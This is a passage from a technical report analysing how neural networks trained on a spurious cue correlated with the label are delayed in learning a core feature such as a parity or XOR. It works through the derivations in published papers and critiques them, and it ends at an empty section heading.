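At g = 0 this factor equals 4p(1 − p), and for large g it approaches the square root of that value, 2√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 it rises from 4 percent at g = 0 to 12 percent at g = 2, and levels off at 20 percent. The learned cue therefore shrinks the core feature's gradient most at the beginning.

Minimizing the paper's loss formula shows that, as g grows without limit, the best cue output falls to half its initial value, ½ log(p/(1 − p)), and not to zero as the paper claims. At p = 0.99, it falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The linear model reached the same plateau in a different way, which supports the corrected value. This value also strengthens the paper's conclusion that learned cues persist.

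The exceptions become correct only when the core part's output exceeds the cue part's. The two are equal at g = ½ log(2p/ε − 1), which is 1.4 at 10 percent exceptions, 2.6 at 1 percent and 3.8 at 0.1 percent. A higher p therefore slows the core part and also increases the output it must reach before conflict accuracy rises. For a feature like a high-degree parity, most of the training time probably passes before the core part has any sizeable output, so this higher threshold matters little. It matters a good deal when the core feature is available as an input, and it accounts for the logarithm in the linear model's time for strong cues.

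### The role of the loss

With squared loss, ½(f − y)², the residual is 1 − y·f. It starts at 1 and can exceed 1 on badly misclassified examples. The calculation below is this report's own, because Qiu and colleagues treat only the logistic loss.

The best output from the cue alone is (2p − 1) times the cue. Majority examples then have residual 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p), and minority examples have residual 1 + (2p − 1) = 2p. The total push on the core part is

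p · 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 2p = 4p(1 − p) = 1 − (2p − 1)²

Without the correlation every residual is 1, so the ratio is again 4p(1 − p), and each group again supplies half of the gradient. The ratio can also be written as 1 − (2p − 1)². The label is ±1 with a variance of 1, the cue explains (2p − 1)² of that variance, and the model has to learn the core feature from the remainder.

The two losses agree, but the same steps give 2√(p(1 − p)) for the exponential loss, so the implied delay factor is about 5 at p = 0.99 and 16 at p = 0.999. As in the linear model, the exponential loss shortens the delay by putting extra weight on badly misclassified examples.

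At p = 1 the cue matches the label in every training example, so the residual shrinks to zero under both squared and logistic loss, but much faster under squared loss. If the network learns the cue at speed k, the squared-loss residual is e^(−kt). Under logistic loss, the cue's output grows like log(kt), and the residual falls only as 1/(kt). For k = 1, the logistic residual is about 0.10 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 100, whereas the squared-loss residual is already below 0.0001 at t = 10.

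*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* supports this picture for networks with a hidden ReLU layer. In its exact solution for a strongly simplified dataset under logistic loss, the output also grows roughly like log t. The paper also analyzes the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. Under that loss, the output grows exponentially until it reaches 1 and then learning stops, so a network that reaches 1 by using the cue has no gradient left for learning the core feature.

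The difference between the losses affects whether the core feature can emerge when the data has no exceptions to the correlation. Under squared loss, the total push over infinite time is 1/k, so a core part that needs more than that never emerges. Under logistic loss, the total push up to time t is about log(kt)/k, which grows without limit, so a core part that needs a push of P eventually emerges, at a time of about e^(kP)/k. With k = 10 and P = 1, this is about 2,200 time units, compared with 2 when there is no correlation.

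Under logistic loss, the delay before the core feature emerges at all levels off once ε is small enough, instead of continuing to follow 1/(4ε). For a cue that the network learns a hundred times faster than the core feature, this maximum delay is longer than any real training run. Even after the core feature emerges, conflict accuracy could stay at zero, as it does in the linear model at p = 1 with a stronger cue.

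### Gradient starvation

The factor 4p(1 − p) quantifies gradient starvation in one setting. The two papers that established the term "gradient starvation" measure something else, and neither gives a learning time for a core feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction q contains another. (The paper writes λ for q, which is neither p nor ε.) Both features identify the class perfectly. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Theorem 6.1 then limits the network's confidence on an example that contains only the rarer feature to

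1/(1 + e^(−q · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network is 99.99 percent confident on the training examples but at most 72 percent confident on the rare feature alone. The theorem describes the network at one moment, and the frequent feature determines when that moment occurs. It also attributes starvation to rarity, but a core feature such as a cow's shape is present in every photograph of a cow. If q is 1, the bound becomes 1 − δ, which doesn't imply starvation.

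The paper's experiment is closer to the cows and camels example. It used brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, which created a cue with p = 1. The trained network scored 100 percent on test images with the same change and 43.2 percent on unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. The paper attributes this to features such as whiskers being rarer than brightness, but their being harder to learn could explain it equally well.

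*Gradient Starvation* (the later paper) studies very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their weights, trained on logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. It defines a feature as a direction in the space of the network's gradients, with a strength that the data determine. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves in Theorem 2 that when two coupled features differ in strength, the stronger one starves the weaker.

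The theorem describes the optimum, so it can't be used to distinguish a feature the network learns slowly from one it never learns. An example in the paper suggests that starvation can be permanent in practice. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two interlocking classes of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could separate them, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimizer all failed to bring back the curve. The example corresponds to p = 1, because no training point contradicted the simpler rule after the shift.

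### Analyses of early training

A separate line of work follows the cue's growth in the first phase of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, which at first behaves almost like a linear model. With two balanced classes, their Theorem 4.1 makes the cue's contribution to the output, relative to the core feature's, equal to

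(2p − 1) · (size of cue)²/(size of core)²

up to small errors. A further theorem covers a later point in training, when this nearly linear phase has converged. If the minority is small enough, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is then at most about √2 times the ratio of the cue's noise level to the core feature's, each measured relative to the feature's size. For a cue with a tenth of the core feature's relative noise, the limit is 0.14, where a perfect output would be 1. This caps the core feature at a particular moment and leaves open when it grows beyond the cap.

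Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a small convolutional network with a cubic activation function. In such a network, a feature's weight grows in proportion to its own square, so a modest early lead soon becomes overwhelming. Let β_s and β_c be the sizes of the cue and the core feature. The network learns the cue first if

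β_c³ < β_s³ · (2p − 1)

A cue 20 percent larger than the core feature meets this condition once p exceeds 0.79. If the core feature is larger than the cue, the network learns the core feature first at any p. The paper gives a learning time only for the cue, about 1/(η · β_s³ · σ₀) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. The theorem covers training only up to that point, when the core feature's weights are still close to their starting values and conflict accuracy is zero.

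Fazla and Hashemi work with very wide networks. At the start, the cue's part of the output grows at speed β_s(2p − 1)/2 and the core part at β_c/2, where the two β's are now strengths in a different sense from those of Deng and colleagues. Again the core feature's initial speed does not depend on p. But their Theorem 2 goes one step further and gives the rate at which the core part's speed changes:

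−⅛ · [β_c² + β_c · β_s · (2p − 1)²]

The first term is the core feature's own saturation. The second is the cue's effect on the core feature, and it contains the same (2p − 1)² as the squared-loss formula above. One factor of 2p − 1 comes from how fast the network learns the cue, and the other from how much of the label the cue explains. The expression shows that the slowdown from full speed to 4p(1 − p) begins more steeply when the cue is stronger. It holds only at the first instant, so it can't be used to calculate when the network will have learned the core feature.

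These three analyses all use 2p − 1 to measure the cue's early strength, but estimating the delay from that quantity gives a value that is far too low. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, 2p − 1 rises only from 0.98 to 0.998, so the model learns the cue barely faster, while the gradient left for the core feature falls by a factor of ten.

*Bias in Motion* is the exception, because it gives timescales for both features. Its data form two clusters, and which cluster a point belongs to serves as the cue. The label depends on a score that varies within each cluster. A linear classifier trained on fresh examples with squared loss approaches its final state exponentially, at two rates:

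cue: 1/(η(v + Δ)); core feature: 1/(ηΔ)

Here v measures the squared distance of the clusters from the origin and Δ is the variance within a cluster. In the paper's example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and the cue gives the correct label for 90 percent of the points. The timescales are then 0.12 for the cue and 20 for the core feature, with time measured as the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The classifier therefore aligns with the cue about 160 times faster.

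This ratio does not measure how much the cue delays the core feature. The core feature's timescale contains no term for the correlation, so with the same Δ it would be 20 even if the clusters were unrelated to the label. The classifier learns the cue much sooner, but this does not change the rate at which it approaches the core feature, because the variance that the cue leaves unexplained stays at Δ. A continuous score can keep this variance within each cluster while its average shifts, which makes the exceptions rarer and moves them closer to the boundary. With a core feature of ±1, the variance would have to shrink to 4p(1 − p) as the correlation strengthened.

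The correlation in this model also becomes stronger if Δ shrinks while the clusters' average scores stay fixed, and then the core feature is learned more slowly. By this report's calculation from the normal distribution, its timescale is 3.3 times longer at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.9, and another 1.8 times longer at p = 0.999. The corresponding factors in the table for 4p(1 − p) are about 9 and 10. The same loss and kind of classifier can therefore produce a delay that grows as 1/ε, one that grows roughly as log(1/ε), or no delay, depending on how the core feature varies among examples that share the cue.

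## A full training analysis for one nonlinear task

Qiu and colleagues assumed, without proof, that training fits the cue before the core feature begins to emerge. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove something close to this for one small task. They show that a two-layer network, trained in the usual way from random weights, reaches a point where it gets almost every exception wrong. Their theorem covers a limited number of steps, so they use simulations and a simplified calculation to study what happens later.

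### Why XOR is harder than the cue

Every example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This rule is called XOR ("exclusive or"). The third number, x₃, is the cue, which equals the label with probability 1 − ε. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random and irrelevant.

XOR is a parity of two inputs with its sign reversed, so neither x₁ nor x₂ helps predict the label on its own. A weighted sum of the two doesn't help either, because flipping both signs reverses the sum but leaves the label unchanged. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is therefore right on one example of each such pair and wrong on the other. A classifier can use the cue, however, without combining it with another input.

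A network can compute XOR with four ReLU neurons:

f = ½ · [σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)]

Here σ is the ReLU function. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first term is 2, the others are 0, and the output is +1, which is correct. The network has to learn neurons whose weights on the two inputs are equal in size and have the right relative sign.

This search starts slowly because each extra input in a product weakens the initial signal, as with the parities in the gradient analysis. The XOR signal is of order 1/√d, while the cue's signal does not shrink with d.

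Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure difficulty by the "leap", the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at the same time. XOR has a leap of 2. If the label also depended on x₁ alone, the network could find x₁ first and x₂ afterwards, and the leap would be 1. The cue x₃ does not help the network find x₁ or x₂ in this way, because the XOR does not depend on x₃.

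Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training on one fresh example per step takes about d steps for a leap of 1 or 2, up to logarithmic factors, but about d³ for a leap of 4. By this estimate, the core feature here, XOR, is only slightly harder to learn than the cue, unlike the high-degree parities in the gradient analysis.

### Learning XOR without a cue

Measuring a delay requires knowing how long XOR takes to learn on its own. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns XOR within C · log(d)/η steps, where C is an unspecified constant. Both layers are trained at once on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of slightly more than d examples at each step. Training needs d times a power of log d examples in total, whereas methods that keep the network close to its initial weights need about d².

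The log d arises because the weights on x₁ and x₂ start very small and grow exponentially. Two examples that differ only in the signs of both x₁ and x₂ have the same label. If a neuron is on for both examples, their updates to its weights on x₁ and x₂ cancel. An update remains only if flipping the signs switches the neuron on or off, which requires the contribution of x₁ and x₂ to outweigh the rest of the neuron's input. The probability of this is proportional to the size of the weights on x₁ and x₂, so these weights grow at a rate proportional to their size.

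A neuron's XOR weight is the useful part of these weights, which lies along x₁ − x₂ if the neuron raises the output and along x₁ + x₂ if it lowers the output. Under Glasgow's gradient formula, the XOR weight grows by a factor of about e^(0.4τ), where the time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A random neuron's XOR weight starts at about 1/√d of its total weight, so it takes about 1.25 · log d time units to grow as large as the rest, or about 5.8 units for d = 100. A shorter second phase then enlarges the XOR weights and balances the four directions.

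Later work suggests that this baseline also holds for other networks and input distributions. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) also shows that the number of steps is logarithmic in d, for a network with a quadratic activation and a fixed output layer. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the result to normally distributed inputs, where many examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. The number of examples is still d times a power of log d, but the bound on the final loss shrinks extremely slowly as d grows. Neither analysis includes a cue, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only inputs of ±1.

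### How the cue takes over

LaBonte and Muthukumar keep Glasgow's network and training procedure and add the correlation with x₃. Each neuron has a weight on x₃, called the cue weight, and an output weight that sets the strength and direction of the neuron's effect on the network's output. They divide training into three phases.

In Phase Ia, the neurons' cue weights come to have the same signs as their output weights. A neuron whose two weights share a sign supports the cue, because it responds more strongly when x₃ has that sign and moves the output the same way. In about half of the neurons the signs differ at first, and the gradient pushes their cue weights through zero. This takes very little time because the initial cue weights are so small. For d = 100 and a learning rate of 0.05, the paper's expression gives about 4 steps, ignoring the constant factor.

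In phase Ib the cue weight v grows exponentially:

dv/dτ ≈ (½ − ε) · (v + θ)

Here θ is the total size of a neuron's initial weights, and we take v to be positive because only its size matters from now on. The XOR weight can also grow exponentially, and the cue does not slow its growth yet. The cue weight gets ahead because the term θ increases it from the first step, while the corresponding term for the XOR weight is smaller by a factor of √d, up to powers of log d.

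The strength of the correlation has little effect on this race. The rate ½ − ε rises only from 0.4 to 0.499 as the exceptions fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. By the end of phase Ib, the network's answer equals x₃ on almost every input. The proof up to this point holds for any fixed ε below ½, so for large enough d, even a network trained with 30 percent exceptions relies almost entirely on the cue for a time.

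Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have a margin close to some value γ and the exceptions a margin close to −γ, where γ is proportional to the average squared cue weight. The cue weight follows

dv/dτ ≈ v · [1 − ε − ψ(γ)], with ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

As in the linear model, the bracketed term is the majority's push towards the cue minus the exceptions' push against it. When there are very few exceptions, this term is close to e^(−γ), so the cue weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

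The XOR weight almost stops growing, for two reasons. One is the familiar shrinking of the residuals: the majority examples' residuals fall like e^(−γ).

The other reason has no counterpart in a linear model. Once the cue weight is much larger than the neuron's other weights, x₃ alone determines whether the neuron is on. Flipping x₁ and x₂ then almost never switches it, and the chance that it does falls faster than any power of 1/d. An example and its flipped copy therefore push on the neuron almost equally hard in opposite directions, and their effects cancel. This is true even of the exceptions, which have residuals near 1 and push hard on any neuron that is on. In the linear model every exception raised the core weight, but here the exceptions give a neuron controlled by the cue almost no XOR signal.

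| Phase | Steps, omitting constant factors | Cue weight at the end | XOR weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d/d)/η | Still small, with the same sign as the output weight | Still about θ/√d |
| Ib | log log d/η | θ times a power of log d | At most θ/√d times a power of log d |
| II | [log d/log log d + log(1/θ)]/η | About √(log log d) | Larger by at most a further power of log d |

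### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.2 requires ε to be far below 1/log d, in the sense that ε · log d goes to zero as d grows. The other conditions are technical:

- The learning rate is far below 1/log³ d.
- The number of neurons is far above log⁵ d and at most a power of d.
- The initial weights are small.
- Each batch contains far more than d · log⁶(d)/θ² fresh examples.

With probability approaching 1 as d grows, the network then correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − d^(−C) of majority inputs and at most a fraction d^(−C) of exceptions. The constant C is large, so accuracy on the exceptions is practically zero, far below the 50 percent of random guessing.

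The size of the initial weights, θ, determines when this holds. If θ is the inverse of a power of log d, as in Glasgow's theorem, the guarantee applies after about log d/(η · log log d) steps. XOR alone takes log d/η steps, which is more by a factor of log log d, or only 2.6 for d = 1,000,000. If θ is the inverse of a power of d, the number of steps matches log d/η, but the batches must be larger by a power of d. LaBonte and Muthukumar also suggest that initial weights this small make the network learn XOR even more slowly.

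A shortage of exceptions cannot explain the failure. If ε is 1/log² d, for example, every batch contains far more than d exceptions, and the network still misclassifies nearly all new ones.

But the theorem describes the network only at a certain step, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR soon afterwards. The theorem also doesn't give a delay factor, because both it and Glasgow's theorem leave constant factors unspecified.

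With the larger initial weights, a network without the cue would also still be learning when the guarantee applies, because growing out of the small start takes on the order of log d/η steps. The cue still slows the XOR weights, which by then have grown by at most a power of log d. Without the cue, they would have grown by a factor that exceeds every power of log d once d is large enough.

The proof requires ε to be well below 1/log d because of where Phase II ends. By definition, that is when the margin γ reaches about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. The cue weight grows up to that point only if e^(−γ) stays above ε. If ε is much smaller still, the same equation implies that growth continues past that point until e^(−γ) is about ε, which takes time of order 1/(ε · log(1/ε)). The suppression of XOR would probably last about as long, though the theorem does not extend that far.

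### When exceptions are more common

If ε stays constant as d grows, the cue's margin reaches the point where the two pushes balance:

γ* = log((1 − ε)/ε)

This fixed point is the best cue-only output from the gradient analysis. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the cue weight overshoots it, after which the bracket in the weight's equation turns negative and the weight shrinks. As the weight falls, the suppression weakens and XOR may emerge.

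The same sequence appears in their simulations, which use networks with d = 100, ten neurons, θ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 fresh examples. At ε = 0.1, one run goes through the three phases in order, with the XOR weights still suppressed in phase II. When ε is large enough, the cue weights rise exponentially and then fall, and several neurons develop large XOR weights at around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. In runs with 50 neurons, the exceptions' average margin stays far below zero for small ε, but for larger ε the network eventually classifies both groups perfectly.

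In these runs each neuron ends up with either a large XOR weight or a large cue weight, and a larger ε leads to more XOR neurons. The cue weights do not disappear even when ε is large.

The simulations fall well outside the theorem's conditions. For d = 100, log⁵ d is about 2,000 neurons and d · log⁶(d)/θ² is about 10 billion examples per batch. The phases therefore seem to occur under weaker conditions than the proof requires. The evidence that XOR emerges later comes from plots of individual runs at a few values of ε, so it does not establish how the time depends on ε.

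Overshooting is also an incomplete explanation. With small steps, the equation for the cue weight raises it to the fixed point and keeps it there, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a smooth approach in their simplified model. Something else must therefore push the weight back down. Their appendix contains a likely cause, the growth of the XOR weight. As that weight grows, the majority margins rise and the majority examples push the cue weight up less, while the exceptions still push it down. The cue weight would then fall partly as a result of learning XOR.

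### A formula for the crossing time

To estimate when XOR overtakes the cue, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the network to a single representative neuron with XOR weight u and cue weight v. Its output weight a equals v, because the two layers' weights stay almost equal in size during phase II. The margins are

M = a(u + v) for the majority and m = a(u − v) for the exceptions.

With r_M and r_m for the corresponding residuals, the weights follow

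du/dτ = a² · [(1 − ε) · r_M + ε · r_m] · u

dv/dτ = a · [(1 − ε) · r_M − ε · r_m]

The two bracketed expressions equal the speeds of the core weight and the cue weight in the two-weight linear model with equal features. The factors of a and the final factor of u are new. The factor of u makes the XOR weight grow at a rate proportional to its current value.

Lemma 5.1 has two parts. Without any XOR weight, v settles at √γ*. Suppose then that v starts at this value and u at a tiny value w₀, and ignore the effect of u on the margins. The bracket in the equation for u is then 2ε(1 − ε), half of the factor 4p(1 − p). Since a² = γ*, the XOR weight grows as w₀ · e^(Rτ), with

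R = 2ε(1 − ε) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

It catches up with the cue weight at

τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/R

At that moment m passes through zero, so the model starts to classify the exceptions correctly. The crossing time is therefore the learning time when conflict accuracy is the criterion for learning.

A typical initial XOR weight in the simulations is θ/√d = 0.001. The formula then gives these values:

| ε | γ* | R | Crossing time τ* | Steps at learning rate 0.05 |
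|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 265 | 5,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 33 | 660 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 16 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0138 | 571 | 11,400 |

For ε between 0.1 and 0.4, the formula gives 16 to 33 time units. In the simulations, XOR emerged at 25 units (500 steps), which is the same order of magnitude.

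As the exceptions become rarer, the crossing time grows slightly more slowly than 1/ε. It rises by a factor of 4.6 from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 and by 6.8 from 0.01 to 0.001, where a 1/ε law would give 10 each time. The bracket 2ε(1 − ε) shrinks almost in proportion to ε, but a stronger correlation also leads to a larger cue weight, and the neuron's output weight grows with it. The larger output weight amplifies the gradient on all of the neuron's incoming weights, including the XOR weight. This adds the factor log((1 − ε)/ε) to R and partly offsets the smaller residuals. For very small ε the crossing time is roughly log(1/w₀)/(2ε · log(1/ε)), which still diverges. A power law fitted to the values between 0.1 and 0.001 would have an exponent of about 0.75, which might wrongly suggest that the 1/ε law fails badly.

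The formula fails near ε = 0.5. A weaker correlation should make XOR easier to learn, but the predicted time rises from 16 units at ε = 0.2 to 265 at ε = 0.49. This happens because the model sets the output weight equal to the cue weight, which settles near zero when there is hardly any correlation. With almost no output weight, the neuron's XOR weight can barely grow. In a real network, the neuron's other weights also sustain its output weight, and the network learns XOR without any cue. The formula's crossing time at ε = 0.5 is infinite, so it can't serve as the baseline for a delay factor.

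### What the simplified model leaves out

The lemma starts with the cue weight already at equilibrium. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that the climb to equilibrium adds a modest amount of time and changes the XOR weight only by a constant factor. This is correct for a fixed ε, but the factor is roughly 1/√ε, or about 30 at ε = 0.001, so when exceptions are rare, much of the XOR weight's growth happens before the cue weight reaches equilibrium. Numerically integrating the same equations from a cue weight of 0.01 gives crossing times of about 30, 75 and 355 units for ε = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, compared with the lemma's 18, 84 and 571. Over this range, the delay therefore grows noticeably more slowly as ε shrinks than the formula indicates.

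The lemma also leaves out the effect of the XOR weight on the margins. This approximation is accurate while the XOR weight is much smaller than the cue weight, and the paper shows that the resulting error in the crossing time does not depend on w₀. The error does depend on ε, because the effect matters mainly during the last tenfold growth of the XOR weight, which by the formula takes about 6 time units at ε = 0.1 but 167 at ε = 0.001.

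Using one neuron to represent the whole network is the most doubtful step. The simplified model takes its equation for u from an upper bound in the theorem's proof and treats that bound as an equality. The bound limits how fast the XOR weight can grow but does not show that it grows.

If x₃ fully controls a neuron, the neuron's XOR weight should shrink. Two examples that differ only in the signs of x₁ and x₂ have the same label, but the XOR weight raises the margin of one and lowers the margin of the other. The example with the lower margin has the larger residual, so it contributes more to the gradient, and its contribution reduces the XOR weight. A network with only one such neuron would never learn XOR.

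The growth must therefore come from neurons that the cue does not fully control. This fits the simulations, where the neurons with large XOR weights have small cue weights. Such neurons lack the cue neurons' large output weights, so the factor that made the crossing time grow more slowly than 1/ε may not apply to them.

A rough alternative estimate multiplies Glasgow's growth rate of 0.4 by 4p(1 − p). For d = 100, the XOR weight then needs about 16, 146 and 1,444 time units at ε = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to catch up with the neuron's other weights. These times follow the 1/ε law closely, and at ε = 0.5 the estimate gives the correct baseline of 5.8. It assumes that the cue stops dominating some neurons early in training, which no one has proved. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not analyze many interacting neurons, but they propose doing so in the limit of an infinitely wide network, where one can track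 the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of each neuron.

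## Experiments with unlimited fresh data

Several of the growth rates derived so far depend on unproven assumptions. Qiu and colleagues measured the delay directly by training small networks at different levels of agreement, drawing fresh examples for every batch, and recording how long each network took to learn the core feature.

### The two tasks

The inputs are again strings of bits, and the features come from two families of functions. One family is the parities from the gradient analysis. For example, the parity of (+1, −1, −1) is +1, and flipping any one bit changes it to −1.

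The other family is the staircase functions, which add up products that each contain one more bit than the last:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

The function is +1 if this sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. For (+1, −1, +1) the terms are +1, −1 and −1, so the sum is −1 and the function is −1. A network can learn a staircase gradually, but not a parity. With three bits, x₁ alone matches the function on 75 percent of inputs, so a network can find x₁ first and then use it to find x₂. Training time therefore grows polynomially with the degree d for staircases, but exponentially for parities. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more like real data, because learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones.

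In each experiment, the core feature and the cue come from the same family but use separate bits. The paper shows learning curves for a degree-10 core parity with a degree-4 cue, and for a degree-14 core staircase with a degree-7 cue.

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.5 and no weight decay. They counted how many epochs of 10,000 fresh examples it took for the core correlation to reach 0.95, and ran each Boolean setting 30 times. A network that follows only the cue has a core correlation of 0, because the cue matches the label on exactly half of the balanced test data.

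### Learning time and agreement

Learning time changed little until agreement reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. For parities, learning became much slower still above 0.9. Even at 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly.

At a correlation strength of 0.99, an epoch still contains about 100 exceptions, and a batch of 64 contains at least one about 47 percent of the time. The result therefore shows that a correlation this strong does not block learning when the supply of exceptions is unlimited.

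The network gradually forgot the cue at an agreement of about 0.6, but not at high agreement.

### A threshold or a smooth curve

A smooth curve can also produce the flat stretch and steep rise that Qiu and colleagues interpret as a threshold, beyond which they see "a sudden and substantial increase" in training time. If the delay factor is 1/(4p(1−p)), as the gradient analysis suggests, it is only 1.04 at p = 0.6, 1.19 at 0.7 and 1.56 at 0.8, but 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99.

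The apparent threshold in these values depends on where the chart's axis ends. In a bar chart whose tallest bar, at 0.99, is 10 centimetres high, the bars at 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.4 and 0.6 centimetres high, so the chart looks flat up to 0.8. If the chart stops at 0.9 and its tallest bar is again 10 centimetres high, the same two bars are 3.6 and 5.6 centimetres high, and the flat stretch disappears. If time were plotted against ε on logarithmic axes, the curve would approach a straight line for small ε.

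Qiu and colleagues suggest two causes for a threshold. One is that the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain agreement. Their own Lemma 1 allows a check. The table applies it to a core parity of degree 10 in strings of 21 bits. (The formula needs an odd number of bits. The experiments that vary the cue's degree use 20.)

| Degree of the cue | Cue gradient relative to core gradient as p approaches 1 | Agreement at which the two are equal |
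|---|---|---|
| 2 | 347 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.82 |

For a cue of degree 4, the crossover is at 0.52, well below 0.8. The learning curves agree with this, since a network can forget the cue at 0.6 only if it has first learned it. The explanation fits staircases better. Each product in a degree-14 staircase has a correlation of 0.21 with the label, and each product in a degree-7 cue has a correlation of 0.31 · (2p − 1), so the two are equal at p = 0.84. Under this explanation, a rise near 0.8 in both tasks would be a coincidence, whereas on the smooth curve the rise is in the same place whatever the degrees.

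The other suggested cause is that the cue is hard to unlearn by gradient descent when agreement is high. This is probably true, but the theory doesn't imply that the difficulty begins abruptly. The cue's best output, log(p/(1−p)), rises steadily from 0.4 at p = 0.6 to 1.4 at 0.8 and 2.2 at 0.9. Also, at p = 0.6 the network forgot the cue while it was learning the core feature, so the forgetting may be a result of that learning rather than a condition for it.

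The smooth curve also has some experimental support. Its derivation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the cue and the core feature, and Qiu and colleagues found this separation in both tasks. The neurons that ended up with large weights on the core bits were those whose weights on the cue bits had not spiked early. Almost all the neurons that specialized in the cue remained specialized in it. A four-layer network trained on a staircase task showed a similar division.

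However, the derivation fits parities better than staircases, because it assumes that the network has fully learned the cue while the core part still outputs nothing. This describes the parity runs well, but in the staircase runs the network learned the lower steps of both functions at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also caution, in the first version of their paper, that the lemma shows only that the core gradient will be lower, not what its value will be. Reducing the gradient by a fixed percentage need not increase the learning time by the same percentage.

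One detail of the parity results suggests that the factor 4p(1−p) doesn't account for the whole slowdown. Above p = 0.9, Qiu and colleagues report much slower convergence "after the phase transition", which seems to mean after the abrupt rise in the learning curve. The factor should mainly delay the start of that rise, because the gradient partly recovers once the core feature emerges. The slow convergence afterward could come from the 0.95 criterion. Meeting it requires the core feature's contribution to the output to exceed the cue's on nearly every conflict example, and the cue's contribution is about twice as large at 0.99 as at 0.9. In that case, the measured times would grow somewhat faster than 1/(4p(1−p)).

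Three kinds of measurement could separate a threshold from a smooth curve:

- **Times below 0.8.** A true threshold predicts no change there, and the smooth curve predicts a 19 percent increase at 0.7. This is hard to detect. If individual runs vary by half their average time, 30 runs at each level leave a standard error of about 14 percent on the difference.
- **The same sweep with different cues.** If the initial gradients set the threshold, it should move from about 0.5 to about 0.8 as the cue's degree goes from 2 to 8. The smooth curve keeps its shape for every cue that the network learns much sooner than the core feature.
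- **Times above 0.9.** The smooth curve predicts a ninefold increase from 0.9 to 0.99. The crossing-time formula of LaBonte and Muthukumar for XOR, which is also smooth, predicts a factor of only 4.6.

The published results do not show which account is correct. Qiu and colleagues do not fit a curve to their learning times, and compare the times with the lemma only by noting that stronger correlations slow learning in both. Learning time changes little up to a correlation of 0.8 and then rises steeply, but the model still eventually learns the core feature at 0.99. Both accounts are compatible with this pattern. The smooth curve is the simpler account because it requires nothing beyond the shrinking residuals.

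### Easier and harder cues

Qiu and colleagues varied the cue's degree to test how its complexity affects learning, and kept the core feature the same. In the parity runs, they also kept the total number of bits at 20 so that the core task was equally hard each time. Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a cue of nearly the same complexity as the core feature caused a substantial delay.

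The gradient analysis explains the first of these results but not the second, because its two-stage formula predicts that a cue as hard to learn as the core feature causes no delay.

Differences between runs may explain the second result. The initial weights and the random batches affect how soon a network finds each parity. Suppose the core feature alone would take 1,000 steps, and a hard cue takes anywhere from 700 to 1,100 steps. At p = 0.99, a run is not delayed if the cue takes 1,100 steps. If the cue takes 700 steps, the run does the remaining 300 steps' worth of learning at 4 percent of full speed, so it needs about 8,300 steps in total. If all cue times in the range are equally likely, the average total is about 3,700 steps. Because the cue never speeds a run up, these delays raise the average even though the two features are about equally hard.

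This also fits the wide variation between repeated runs of the parity task when agreement and the cue's degree were both high. In the example above, the time ranges from 1,000 to 8,300 steps at p = 0.99, but only from 1,000 to about 1,012 at p = 0.6, where learning the cue first causes almost no delay. With an easy cue the spread is small again, because the network finds the cue early in every run. Staircase runs differed little from one another, perhaps because a network that learns a function bit by bit depends less on a lucky start.

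This variation makes the delay harder to measure. When a few very slow runs dominate the average, 30 repetitions may be too few to estimate it accurately, and the median can behave quite differently.

### What Adam might change

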